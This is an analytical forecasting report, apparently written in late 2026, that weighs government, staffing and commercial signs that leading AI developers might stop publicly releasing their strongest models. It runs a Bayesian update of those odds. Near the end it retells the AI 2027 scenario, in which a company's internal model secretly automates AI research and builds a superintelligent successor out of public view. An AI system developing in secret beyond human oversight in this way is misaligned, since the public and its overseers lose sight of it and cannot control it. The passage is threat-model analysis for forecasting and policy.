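| Tool | What it could restrict | How outsiders might learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A model the government owns, controls or commissions | Contract notices, court cases or leaks |
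| Export control letter | Foreigners' access to one company's model | A company statement or a sudden loss of service |
| Published export rule | Foreigners' access to a whole class of models | The Federal Register |
| Invention secrecy order | A method described in a patent application | Yearly totals, a protest or the order's later removal |

Whether outsiders notice an export control letter depends largely on when it arrives. Anthropic's customers would have noticed the June letter even if the company had kept quiet, because a product they were using stopped working. If a letter arrived before launch, outsiders would see no such disruption, and the developer might simply say the model was delayed.

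A published rule would be easier to see. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could put models above certain technical limits in a holding category for newly controlled technologies. That would warn all developers at once and let outsiders compare new models against those limits.

Yearly totals of invention secrecy orders are much less useful. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, and the totals don't show how many concern AI, so even a rise of 50 would be hard to interpret.

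### Government as a customer and as the only user

A government contract is often a sign that a company is expanding its sales. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's AI office signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had just introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers who work with classified information. The public couldn't use those models, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 to everyone that August.

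A government contract that limits sales to others is a stronger warning sign than a large contract or one for secret work. Suppose a company sells the same model to the Pentagon, a bank and a student on the same day. The company has released the model, even if the Pentagon runs it on a closed network. If the Pentagon's contract instead forbids the company from selling the model, or anything as good, to the bank and the student, the government has ended public release of that model.

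A shortage of computing power can blur this distinction. In spring 2026, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, it cited national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both existing users and the government. A government could thus get something close to exclusive use by insisting on priority when capacity is short. The objection did not hold for long, as Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

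The government can also influence access to a company's models while in conflict with that company. In March, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Officials were therefore trying to phase out Anthropic's products and to decide who else could use its best model. Tom's Hardware reported that Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use a role in choosing partners against companies it is in conflict with.

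Altman confirmed in July that talks about a possible government stake in OpenAI were continuing, according to Quartz. A shareholder normally profits from sales, so a stake alone would be a reason for OpenAI to keep releasing models. A government right to veto launches or use new models first would be much more worrying.

### How common staff moves are

In June 2025, the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They included OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, and its former chief research officer, Bob McGrew. OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public less than two months later, although someone watching for secret military work could easily have taken the appointments as a warning.

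Such moves have continued in both directions.

| Half-year | Example |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | Army commissions for four technology executives |
| July–December 2025 | Former senators and defence officials join an Anthropic advisory council |
| January–June 2026 | Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic and OpenAI, briefly heads CAISI |
| July–December 2026 | OpenAI's technical staff answer CAISI's questions in Washington before GPT-5.6's public launch |

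All three leading developers released better models in each of these four half-years. Under the rule of succession, four out of four gives an 83% chance of a staff move of this general kind in a half-year when releases continue. Such a move therefore has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2, and seeing one would raise a 5% chance that incremental public releases are ending to only 5.9%. Half-years are a coarse measure, and a complete list would contain many more moves, which would make any single one even weaker evidence.

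Burns's case shows that an appointment may reveal little about a company's plans. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to run CAISI, but left after four days. White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. Anyone who took his appointment as a sign of a growing partnership would have had to reverse that conclusion within a week.

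Secondments and security clearances usually have ordinary explanations too. Anthropic promised in June to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators, as part of an agreement meant to help it release models. A company that sells to the military also needs engineers who can enter secure sites, so a job advert that requires a clearance often means only that the company has a defence customer.

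The type of job matters more. Engineers who install Claude at a military base routinely need a security clearance, but it would be unusual for a company to require one for most of the researchers training its next general-purpose model, because those researchers normally work on a product for everyone. The warning sign would be even stronger if the company also moved them to a secure government site and they stopped publishing. No public evidence suggests that any of the three developers had done this by 1 December.

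### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) explains that the force is a task force to coordinate policy, not a research laboratory, although its name and choice of leader make it sound like a secret weapons programme. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer.

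The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due around 1 February 2027. A recommendation for mandatory approval or government control of the strongest models would be a much stronger warning sign than the force's creation. Clayton has mostly spoken publicly about staying ahead of China, which could justify either fast commercial launches or keeping the best models from foreigners.

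Other new names for government bodies mean even less. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force in November, but National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as coordinating law enforcement against misuse. The same month, the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), its programmes would continue unchanged, and the president had ordered the whole executive branch to adopt the term. A search for new government bodies with "super intelligence" in their names would have found several in two months, none of which controlled model launches.

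### Early signs and reliable signs

The table ranks the signs from earliest to latest, though their order could vary. The ratios for staff moves, testing and restrictions come from the counts above and are upper limits. The other three ratios are guesses because, as far as the public knows, none of those events has happened at a leading developer.

| Sign | Likely timing | Reliability | Likelihood ratio |
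|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments, commissions and new offices | Years or months ahead | Very low | 1.2 |
| Clearances for most core researchers | Months ahead | Moderate | 3 to 5 |
| A law or order allowing mandatory approval | Months ahead | Moderate | 2 to 4 |
| Government testing of a model | Weeks before launch | Very low | 1.17 |
| Government restriction on a launch | At or near launch | Low | 1.67 |
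| The same restriction passing day 60 | Up to 120 days ahead | Moderate | 4 |
| Classification or exclusive government use | Late, or never public | High | About 20 |

Classification is the most reliable sign because a company can't sell a classified model to the public. Suppose the government classifies a leading developer's best general-purpose model in 20% of cases where incremental public release is ending and in 1% of other cases, perhaps for a short review. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so learning of the classification would raise the probability that incremental release is ending from 5% to 51%.

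If outsiders hear of only one in ten cases in which the government classifies a model, hearing nothing lowers the chance that it has happened only from 5% to 4.9%. Staff could be prosecuted for talking about it, and the company might have to give an ordinary but misleading reason for a missing launch. News might come only through a lawsuit or a leak, long after the public had lost access to new models. If the developer had not confirmed that the model existed before the government classified it, the 180-day count would never have started.

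Outsiders may still notice when information stops appearing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that those countries were probably working on a bomb. Similar signs at an AI company might be a research team that stops publishing or an announced model that disappears from the company's plans. Both also happen for commercial reasons, so either would justify further investigation but would not prove government control.

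## Revenue, investors and computing capacity

Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and the computing power to serve them cost $2.4 billion. Anthropic spent much of the difference on building its next models. A developer that stops selling its best model risks losing such income, which is the main commercial reason to expect public release to continue.

The figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published on 26 October, before its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI's filing for a listing is confidential, so outsiders can't examine its accounts in the same way.

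### How customers pay for training

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates from the prospectus how Anthropic divided its computing budget.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
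| Free access, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

In 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, marketing and partner fees. The resulting $10.8 billion over six months more than covered the computing for training, research and internal use, but after salaries and other costs the company had a small operating loss. Investors had put in $141.1 billion by the end of June, and about $131.7 billion remained in cash and short-term investments, according to figures quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

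Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A developer that released nothing for 180 days would have almost no models that new. It would keep some of that revenue, because many customers buy whichever of its models is newest, but they could leave if a rival offered a better one. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut their spending at any time.

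Current revenue is less certain than the revenue in the half-year accounts. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica* reports that Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier. That figure projects a recent rate over a whole year. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $68 billion.

The pressure to sell is weakest at Google, which could use its advertising income to pay for a private model.

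### Paying for a private model

A developer could withhold its best model and earn its revenue from older ones. In August, Anthropic had no plan to release its internal "Model 2", which appeared more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If Anthropic's risk report confirmed that Model 2 was more capable overall than any public model, the 180-day count would end around 10 February 2027, unless a later release such as Fable 5.2 has already matched it. Model 2 would also be the twelfth case of a withheld model and the third unresolved one.

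Older models lose value quickly, though. Yeni Şafak cites Epoch AI's finding that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones. A developer that went six months without publicly releasing a better model would probably be charging for something worse than its customers could download.

The developer could instead use its best model to create and sell other products, such as medicines or software. Software could bring in money quickly, but a new medicine takes years to test.

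Government funding would have to be far larger than it is now. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI companies were worth up to $200 million each, enough to pay for about four days of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.

Investors have given Anthropic enough money to survive a long interruption in sales, but not a permanent end to them. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $105 billion for itself in November. It had also signed purchase contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year and about $447.5 billion due before the end of 2030, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). If Anthropic sold nothing and its payments after the first year were spread evenly, the money would last about 2.4 years, not counting salaries. Revenue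 from older models would make it last longer.

### Falling prices in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI each cut the price of their flagship model by a fifth in November. Anthropic had already made the same cut to its Opus models in September. It said that Opus 5.5 reduced the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, "while preserving our margins".

These price cuts are evidence that the companies still want customers. A company trying to save computing power for its own staff would have little reason to lower prices, since lower prices encourage people to use more. Anthropic says that demand already exceeds its capacity. But the cuts are better evidence about the models on sale than about the next ones, because a company that planned to withhold its next model would still have to compete with its current one.

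Price rises can also be false warning signs. Google scheduled the prices of Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on 1 December, when their introductory offers ended. Even after the increase, both cost half as much per token as Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### When keeping a model private would pay

A company can use a model internally and sell it at the same time. Whether withholding the model is worthwhile therefore depends on what the company gains by not selling it, such as computing power freed for research or a longer lead over rivals, and not on the total value of internal use.

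> Withholding pays if: extra value of keeping the model private > lost revenue − costs saved

Here is an example based partly on Anthropic's accounts. It makes four assumptions:

- The developer would earn $80 billion in the next year if it released the model.
- If it sells only older models, it loses 40% of that, or $32 billion.
- Each dollar of lost revenue saves 19 cents in partner fees and marketing.
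- The developer has already committed to paying for its computing power, so losing customers doesn't reduce that bill. It uses the freed capacity internally.

The developer loses 81 cents for each dollar of lost revenue, so keeping the model private must create at least $25.9 billion of extra value in the year to offset that loss.

At Anthropic's costs, serving those customers took 15 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, or $4.8 billion. If freeing that capacity were the only benefit, each dollar of it would have to produce $5.40 of value internally, whatever share of revenue the developer lost. Buying more capacity would be cheaper unless the price exceeded 5.4 times the usual cost or none was for sale. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity, although it cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts.

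A longer lead over rivals could be a stronger reason to withhold a model. At its offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including employees' options and other share rights, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation* (2026). The $25.9 billion is 1.7% of that. If directors believed a year of exclusive use would add more than 1.7% to the company's long-term value, withholding the model would look profitable.

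| Share of revenue lost | Extra value needed in one year | As a share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.5 billion | 0.4% |
| 40% | $25.9 billion | 1.7% |
| 80% | $51.8 billion | 3.5% |

These figures apply if customers return after a year. If they stayed away for five years, a 40% loss would cost about $130 billion, or 8.6% of the company's value, and rivals would spend much of the lost revenue on training their own models.

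Competition largely determines which row applies. Customers can switch to another company if one withholds its best model, but if all three do so at once, customers have fewer places to go and each company loses less. Commercial pressure is therefore a better safeguard against one developer ending public release alone than against all of them ending it together.

Anthropic estimates that its internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, exceeded its monthly payroll for the first time in April and grew more than 250-fold between January and September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This isn't conclusive evidence that the company is ending public releases, because the estimate assumes that staff get as much value from each token as customers do, and Anthropic was still selling most of its models during this period.

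### What the prospectus tells investors about release

In its IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to identify capabilities it should restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic thus presents withholding a model as an ordinary business decision. CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company also acknowledges new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Anthropic might then have to delay a launch even if it wanted the revenue.

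Anthropic also makes a commercial argument for internal use in the prospectus. It believes that the computing power it gives its staff "compounds these gains", because each version of Claude helps to build the next. thezvi reads this feedback loop as the core of the business plan, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this has a reason to give its staff more computing power, but it still needs customers to pay for it.

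Warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence of a company's plans. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before they go public. Changes between versions are more informative. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) compares successive drafts of filings, but notes that some changes reflect new business developments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2 November version added text on AI safety. The next document to compare should be Anthropic's first annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

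### Whether a stock listing makes withholding harder

On 29 September, the day after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Sam Altman said the company would not go public until it could make "confident safety claims" about its models. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public* (Raj, 2026) reports that he feared a listing would add pressure to put investors' expectations ahead of safety. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have similar fears about profit. But Altman also thought it would be "kind of bad for the world" if OpenAI waited too long to go public.

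OpenAI stayed private but still needed investors. At the time, it was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Bloomberg reported that by 17 November the valuation under discussion was $1.25 trillion. Private investors, like public shareholders, can press for product launches, but outsiders are less likely to hear about the pressure.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little formal power to demand a launch. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the general vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) adds that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. This duty gives the directors a legal basis for withholding a profitable model.

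Shareholders can still sell, but most of those who held shares before the listing can't sell all of them for up to 180 days afterwards, or until about 18 May 2027. Employees also own shares, and they could lose a lot of money if Anthropic announced before that date that it was ending public release and the share price fell.

So far, investors have tolerated developers withholding models. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April unusual for a company preparing to list, but thought it could benefit the company. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $380 billion at the time to $965 billion in a May funding round, though rapid revenue growth probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic had also told investors and customers that it hoped to offer similar models later, and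 investors might react differently if it ruled that out.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would spend as long as necessary on training and deployment and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Under the coding rule for leaders' statements, this counts as a conditional promise.

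The listing probably makes it easier to see if Anthropic is withholding new models, but not much harder for the company to withhold them. Anthropic must now publish regular accounts, which would show a loss of customers. The share price adds some pressure to release models, but the money from the listing makes it easier to survive without a new product.

### How reliable the commercial signs are

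A fall in the share of computing power used to serve customers is at most a weak warning sign. At Anthropic, that share fell from at most 44% in the first half of 2025 to at most 27% a year later, yet the company kept launching better models. Based on this one case, the rule of succession gives an estimated rate of 67% for such falls among developers that continue releasing models, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1.5.

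Outsiders can get a rougher but more frequent measure by dividing revenue by spending on computing. Anthropic earned $0.40 for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Its accounts imply a fall to about $1.72 in the third quarter. A shift towards internal use could cause this, but so could the $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. Anthropic manages all its capacity as a single pool, so it could move computing power from customers to staff without signing or cancelling any contract.

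Usage caps on the top model have the same weakness. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* explains that a company short of capacity may have to limit usage or turn away new customers. In 2026, OpenAI capped Astra messages and Google scheduled price rises. Both kept releasing models. If price rises and caps count as one sign, two cases among three developers give a rate of 60% and a ratio of at most 1.67.

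Developers regularly retire old models, but they normally name a replacement. The retirements that TecAdmin lists for late 2026 include Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which have newer replacements. Retiring a flagship without an equally capable successor would be more worrying. None of the three developers did this in those retirements, so the rule of succession gives an estimated rate of 20%. If such a retirement occurred in half of the cases where a developer ended incremental public release, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5.

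Long-term supply contracts mostly show how much money a company needs to earn. Anthropic's contracts totalled $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Most of the big contracts are hard to leave. The main exception is a contract with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI that will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Anthropic can cancel it on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Anthropic might cancel because it expected fewer customers, or only because cheaper chips had arrived. A company ending public release might also keep such a contract and use the chips for research.

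| Sign | Likelihood ratio | When outsiders could see it | How easy it is to fake or hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller share of computing for customers | At most 1.5 | Weeks after a quarter ends, if the company publishes it | Easy, because the company decides how to classify its use |
| Price rise or usage cap on the top model | At most 1.67 | The same day | Hard to hide from customers |
| Flagship retired without an equal successor | About 2.5 | Often months ahead | Hard |
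| Cancelled supply contract | About 1 | In a filing or news report | Hard for a large listed company |
| Filing states a plan to keep the best models in-house | About 8 | Possibly months ahead | Risky, because investors can sue over false statements |

The ratio of 8 is a guess, which assumes that such a statement would appear in 40% of endings and 5% of other cases. The statement would raise a 5% chance of an ending to 30%, while the other signs would raise it to 12% at most. Price rises, usage caps and model retirements are as easy to see at OpenAI and Google as at Anthropic. The remaining signs are harder to see at OpenAI, which has no public accounts, and at Google, whose accounts cover many other businesses.

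A chip shortage could lead a developer, in the same quarter, to raise prices, cap usage and give customers a smaller share of its computing, so an observer should count all three as one sign. The shortage could also lengthen the gap between launches.

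## Combining the indicators into one assessment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was withholding new models from the public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* describes a narrower hold on some frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.

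Either version is the most direct sign so far that a leading developer might stop releasing its best models. But Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 only three weeks earlier. An observer needs a fixed method for weighing such evidence, one that still works as new evidence arrives.

### A backtest on three partial events

A backtest applies a method to past events to see whether it would have given a warning. No leading developer has ended public release for good, so the closest cases from 2026 are the withholding of Mythos Preview in April, the US government's limits in June and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The table shows how many days before each event outsiders could see an indicator move. For June, it counts the days before the order on Claude Fable 5, which came 14 days before the GPT-5.6 limit.

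| Indicator | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Government limits, 12 June | GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch gaps | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Internal lead | About 14 | 66 | 40 |
| Withheld or restricted models | The event itself | 66 | 52 |
| Statements by leaders and staff | 54 | Silent | 60 |
| Disclosure | Silent | 44 | Silent |
| Government involvement | Silent | About 10 | 56 |
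| Commercial signs | Silent | Silent | Silent |

In April, the only specific warning was the leak of Anthropic's blog post. The February resignations were about the danger of the models, not their release. Anthropic's launch record looked normal, because the current gap between launches was 61 days and the longest so far was 73.

The best warning in June was the executive order on testing models, which came about ten days before the Fable 5 order and three weeks before the GPT-5.6 limit. Axios reported on 29 April that AI companies were becoming less transparent, but that had no obvious connection to a government letter about a jailbreak. Anthropic's own statements were a misleading indicator, because it promised wide access 15 days before the Fable 5 order and kept its promise before the government intervened.

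September had the most warnings. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development. On 19 August, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越"不敢发布"* reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought launches were slowing and internal models were pulling further ahead of public ones. Fortune described training pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI 19 days before the cancellation. Three days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued for slower improvement in capabilities.

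But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra during this period, 15 days after Patel's remarks were published. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that cybersecurity customers would get it first and other paying customers later. Anyone who had expected OpenAI to hold back its next model in August would have been wrong about Astra, although OpenAI did hold back Astra's successor.

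Statements by leaders and staff preceded two of the three events, but people made such statements so often that chance could explain the match. If an observer had raised a 60-day alarm after each gloomy statement from February, July, August, September and November, the alarm would have been on for 58% of the days between 1 February and 30 November. An alarm on for that share of days would catch about 1.7 of three events by chance.

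Launch gaps and commercial signs failed to flag any of the events, but that is a weak reason to drop them. Each time, the public got the affected model, or one at least as good, within 63 days, and launch gaps can reveal only a stop longer than that.

### All the indicators in one table

The table ranks the indicators roughly by likelihood ratio. "Counted" means the rate among developers that continue releasing models comes from a count, usually of two to eight cases. The rate among developers that end release is always an assumption. "Judged" means both rates are guesses. Lead times in days follow from the standard definition, and the others are estimates.

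| Indicator | Likelihood ratio | Basis | Lead time | Faking or hiding it | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification or exclusive government use | 20 | Judged | Late, or never public | Easy to hide | Secrecy |
| Filing states a plan to keep the best models in-house | 8 | Judged | Months | Legally risky to fake | Safety |
| Longest launch gap yet | 4–8 | Counted | 54 days or more | Easy to avoid with small upgrades | Supply |
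| Clearances for most core researchers | 3–5 | Judged | Months | Fairly hard | Secrecy |
| Government restriction passes day 60 | 4 | Counted | Up to 120 days | Hard | Safety |
| System card drops its section on internal use | 2.5–5 | Judged | Months | Easy | Secrecy |
| Developer holds back several models at once | 3 | Counted | Up to 180 days | Easy to announce, costly to keep up | Safety |
| Law or order allows mandatory approval | 2–4 | Judged | Months | Hard | Safety |
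| Staff debate internal-only models | 1.5–4 | Judged | Unknown | Fairly easy | Safety |
| Flagship retired without an equal successor | 2.5 | Counted | Often months | Hard | Supply |
| Internal lag over 100 days | 1.33–3.3 | Counted, upper end judged | Up to 117 days | Easy to hide | Safety |
| Tighter access to restricted versions | At most 1.67 | Counted | Possibly years | Fairly easy | Safety |
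| Government restricts a launch | At most 1.67 | Counted | At or near launch | Hard | Safety |
| Price rise or usage cap on the top model | At most 1.67 | Counted | Unknown | Hard to hide | Supply |
| Smaller share of computing for customers | At most 1.5 | Counted | Unknown | Easy | Supply |
| Leaders call for slower development | At most 1.33 | Counted | Unknown | Easy | Safety |
| Developer announces a withheld model | 1.25 | Counted | 180 days | Easy to exaggerate | Safety |
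| General decline in disclosure | At most 1.25 | Counted | Unknown | Easy | Secrecy |
| Staff moves to or from government | At most 1.2 | Counted | Months or years | Easy to misread | Secrecy |
| Government testing of a model | At most 1.17 | Counted | Weeks | Hard | Safety |

The last column groups the indicators by the cause that most often moves several of them together. "Safety" means worry that models are too good at hacking or too hard to control. This worry can lead to a staff warning, a restricted version, a withheld model and a government order within a few months. "Supply" means a chip shortage or training delays, which can lengthen the gaps between launches and raise prices. "Secrecy" covers what companies hide because of governments and competition.

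The simplest way to avoid counting one event several times is to use only the strongest ratio from each group. This loses some information, because a second safety sign usually adds a little to the first. But counting one event several times is much worse, as the figures for December show.

### A worked update for December 2026

The update estimates the chance that a given developer will meet the standard definition of an ending by 31 December 2027. The prior (the estimate before any of the evidence) is 10%. The rule of succession gave 7% a year from four years of records and 20% from the latest year alone, so 10% is a compromise that gives more weight to the longer record.

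All three developers launched flagship models in November. Such a launch might happen at about 72% of developers that will stop incremental public releases within the next year and at 90% of the rest, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The price cuts at Anthropic and OpenAI came with those launches, so they don't count as separate evidence.

Mills's report of a staff debate about internal-only models has a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 4, and the update uses 2.5. Anthropic's hold gets a likelihood ratio of 3, which is 60% divided by 20%. The 60% is a guess at how often developers ending incremental public release would begin by announcing a hold on several models. None of the three developers had previously announced such a hold and then continued releasing models, so the rule of succession gives a rate of 20% among developers that continue.

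| Date | New entry | Ratio | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | Prior | – | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 9–17 November | Flagship launches | 0.8 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 24 November | Staff debate at Anthropic and OpenAI | 2.5 | 18% | 18% | 8% |
| 30 November | Anthropic's hold | 3, replacing 2.5 | 21% | 18% | 8% |

For Anthropic, the final step is:

> Odds = 1/9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.4/9, which is a chance of 21%

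The hold replaces the staff debate because both belong to the safety group. Earlier signs in that group, such as September's calls for slower development, have lower ratios, so they do not affect the assessment. No sign in the secrecy group had clearly changed, and the update leaves that group's ratio at 1 because outsiders would often not know if one had.

An observer who thought competition made an ending unlikely might start at 5%. One who thought only 2026 resembled 2027 might start at 20%.

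| Prior | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 21% | 18% | 8% |
| 20% | 38% | 33% | 17% |

The choice of prior therefore matters more than the exact wording of Anthropic's hold. If Business Today's narrower account is right and the hold resembles the treatment of Mythos Preview, the hold's ratio falls to about 1.25, the staff debate becomes the strongest safety sign, and Anthropic's figure drops only to 18%. OpenAI's figure rises from 12% to 26% as the staff debate's ratio increases from 1.5 to 4.

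Ignoring the groups would have changed the result far more. Multiplying the indicators for Anthropic's hold, the staff debate, the calls for slower development, the withheld models, the tighter tiers and the June restriction as if they were independent would give 76%, mostly from counting the same worry six times.

### November's launches against the reported debate

The staff debate counts for more than the launches, even though the launches are certain and reports of the debate rely on unnamed sources. A company that decided in November to keep its next model private would still have wanted to sell the one it had ready. Exame likewise notes that OpenAI began offering a conversational version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November, but that this launch had nothing to do with the unreleased systems that staff were debating.

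Signs that OpenAI was preparing its next public model would be better evidence for continued release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had resumed training after cutting off its models' internet access. That makes another model likely, but it doesn't show who will be able to use it.

Anthropic's announcement gave the staff accounts some official support. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a copy of an Axios article, reports that Amodei confirmed some of Mills's reporting, including a later release schedule for frontier models. The same day, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack requires too much computing power to be practical, but it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group.

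None of this confirms a plan for internal-only models. Anthropic's hold is conditional on better detection of misuse, and Anthropic met a similar condition for Mythos-class models within 63 days in the spring. However, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic's internal models could move further ahead of its public ones while releases are on hold. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next pretraining run works against this, as does its 14-day wait before using a new model in research meant to make future models more capable.

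### What the three definitions give

| Developer | Looser | Standard | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Met on 4 October 2026 | 21% | Needs all three developers |
| OpenAI | About 90% | 18% | Needs all three developers |
| Google | No estimate | 8% | Needs all three developers |
| All three at once | No estimate | At most 8% | Under 1% |

Under the looser variant, the public version must be able to do everything the version for vetted customers can. Anthropic has already failed that test on security work, and OpenAI is moving the same way. In an internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI admits the newer model is less useful than the older one for permitted security tasks, according to Infobae. The 90% estimate is a judgement that OpenAI won't reverse this by the end of 2027.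 Google's public versions are too poorly documented for an estimate.

The chance that at least one developer meets the standard definition is 21% assuming OpenAI and Google would end release only if Anthropic did too, and 41% assuming the three decide independently. Their decisions are probably related, because they share rivals, governments and safety worries, so about 30% is a reasonable central estimate.

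Anthropic's hold would qualify as an ending on 29 May 2027 if the count started on 30 November. The count starts only if Anthropic has confirmed that one of the held models is more capable overall than Fable 5.2. The date is provisional because neither Scripps News nor Business Today names the held models or compares them with Fable 5.2.

The stricter variant is almost impossible to meet before the deadline, because all three developers would have to confirm better models by 31 December 2026 and then release no improvement in 2027.

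### Published forecasts

AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is the best-known account of a company keeping its strongest models to itself. As *Beware delaying public deployment* retells it, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a superintelligent successor, Agent-5. Only the leading company and a few senior officials see this happen. The public gets models that are months behind, which contributes to a lack of effective action.

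A scenario is one possible path and has no probability attached, so it can't confirm or contradict a figure of 21%. But it does show a weakness in the standard definition. A company that released every model four months late could have an enormous internal lead during a period of very fast progress without ever reaching day 180. Someone who worries mainly about AI 2027 should therefore watch the internal lead in capability more closely than the length of the delay.

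Events in 2026 partly match the scenario, since the public waited 105 days for a model equal to Mythos Preview. Unlike in the scenario, the public knew that stronger internal systems existed, because Anthropic published a long report on its withheld model and OpenAI included an unreleased model in a public chart.

Rivals' progress affects how long a company can profitably hold back a model. In April, Anthropic told Axios that other companies would release models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's in six to 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity, after 149 days. If Astra counts as similar, even the shortest estimate was about a month too long. The comparison is imperfect because the public version of Astra refuses to write exploits.

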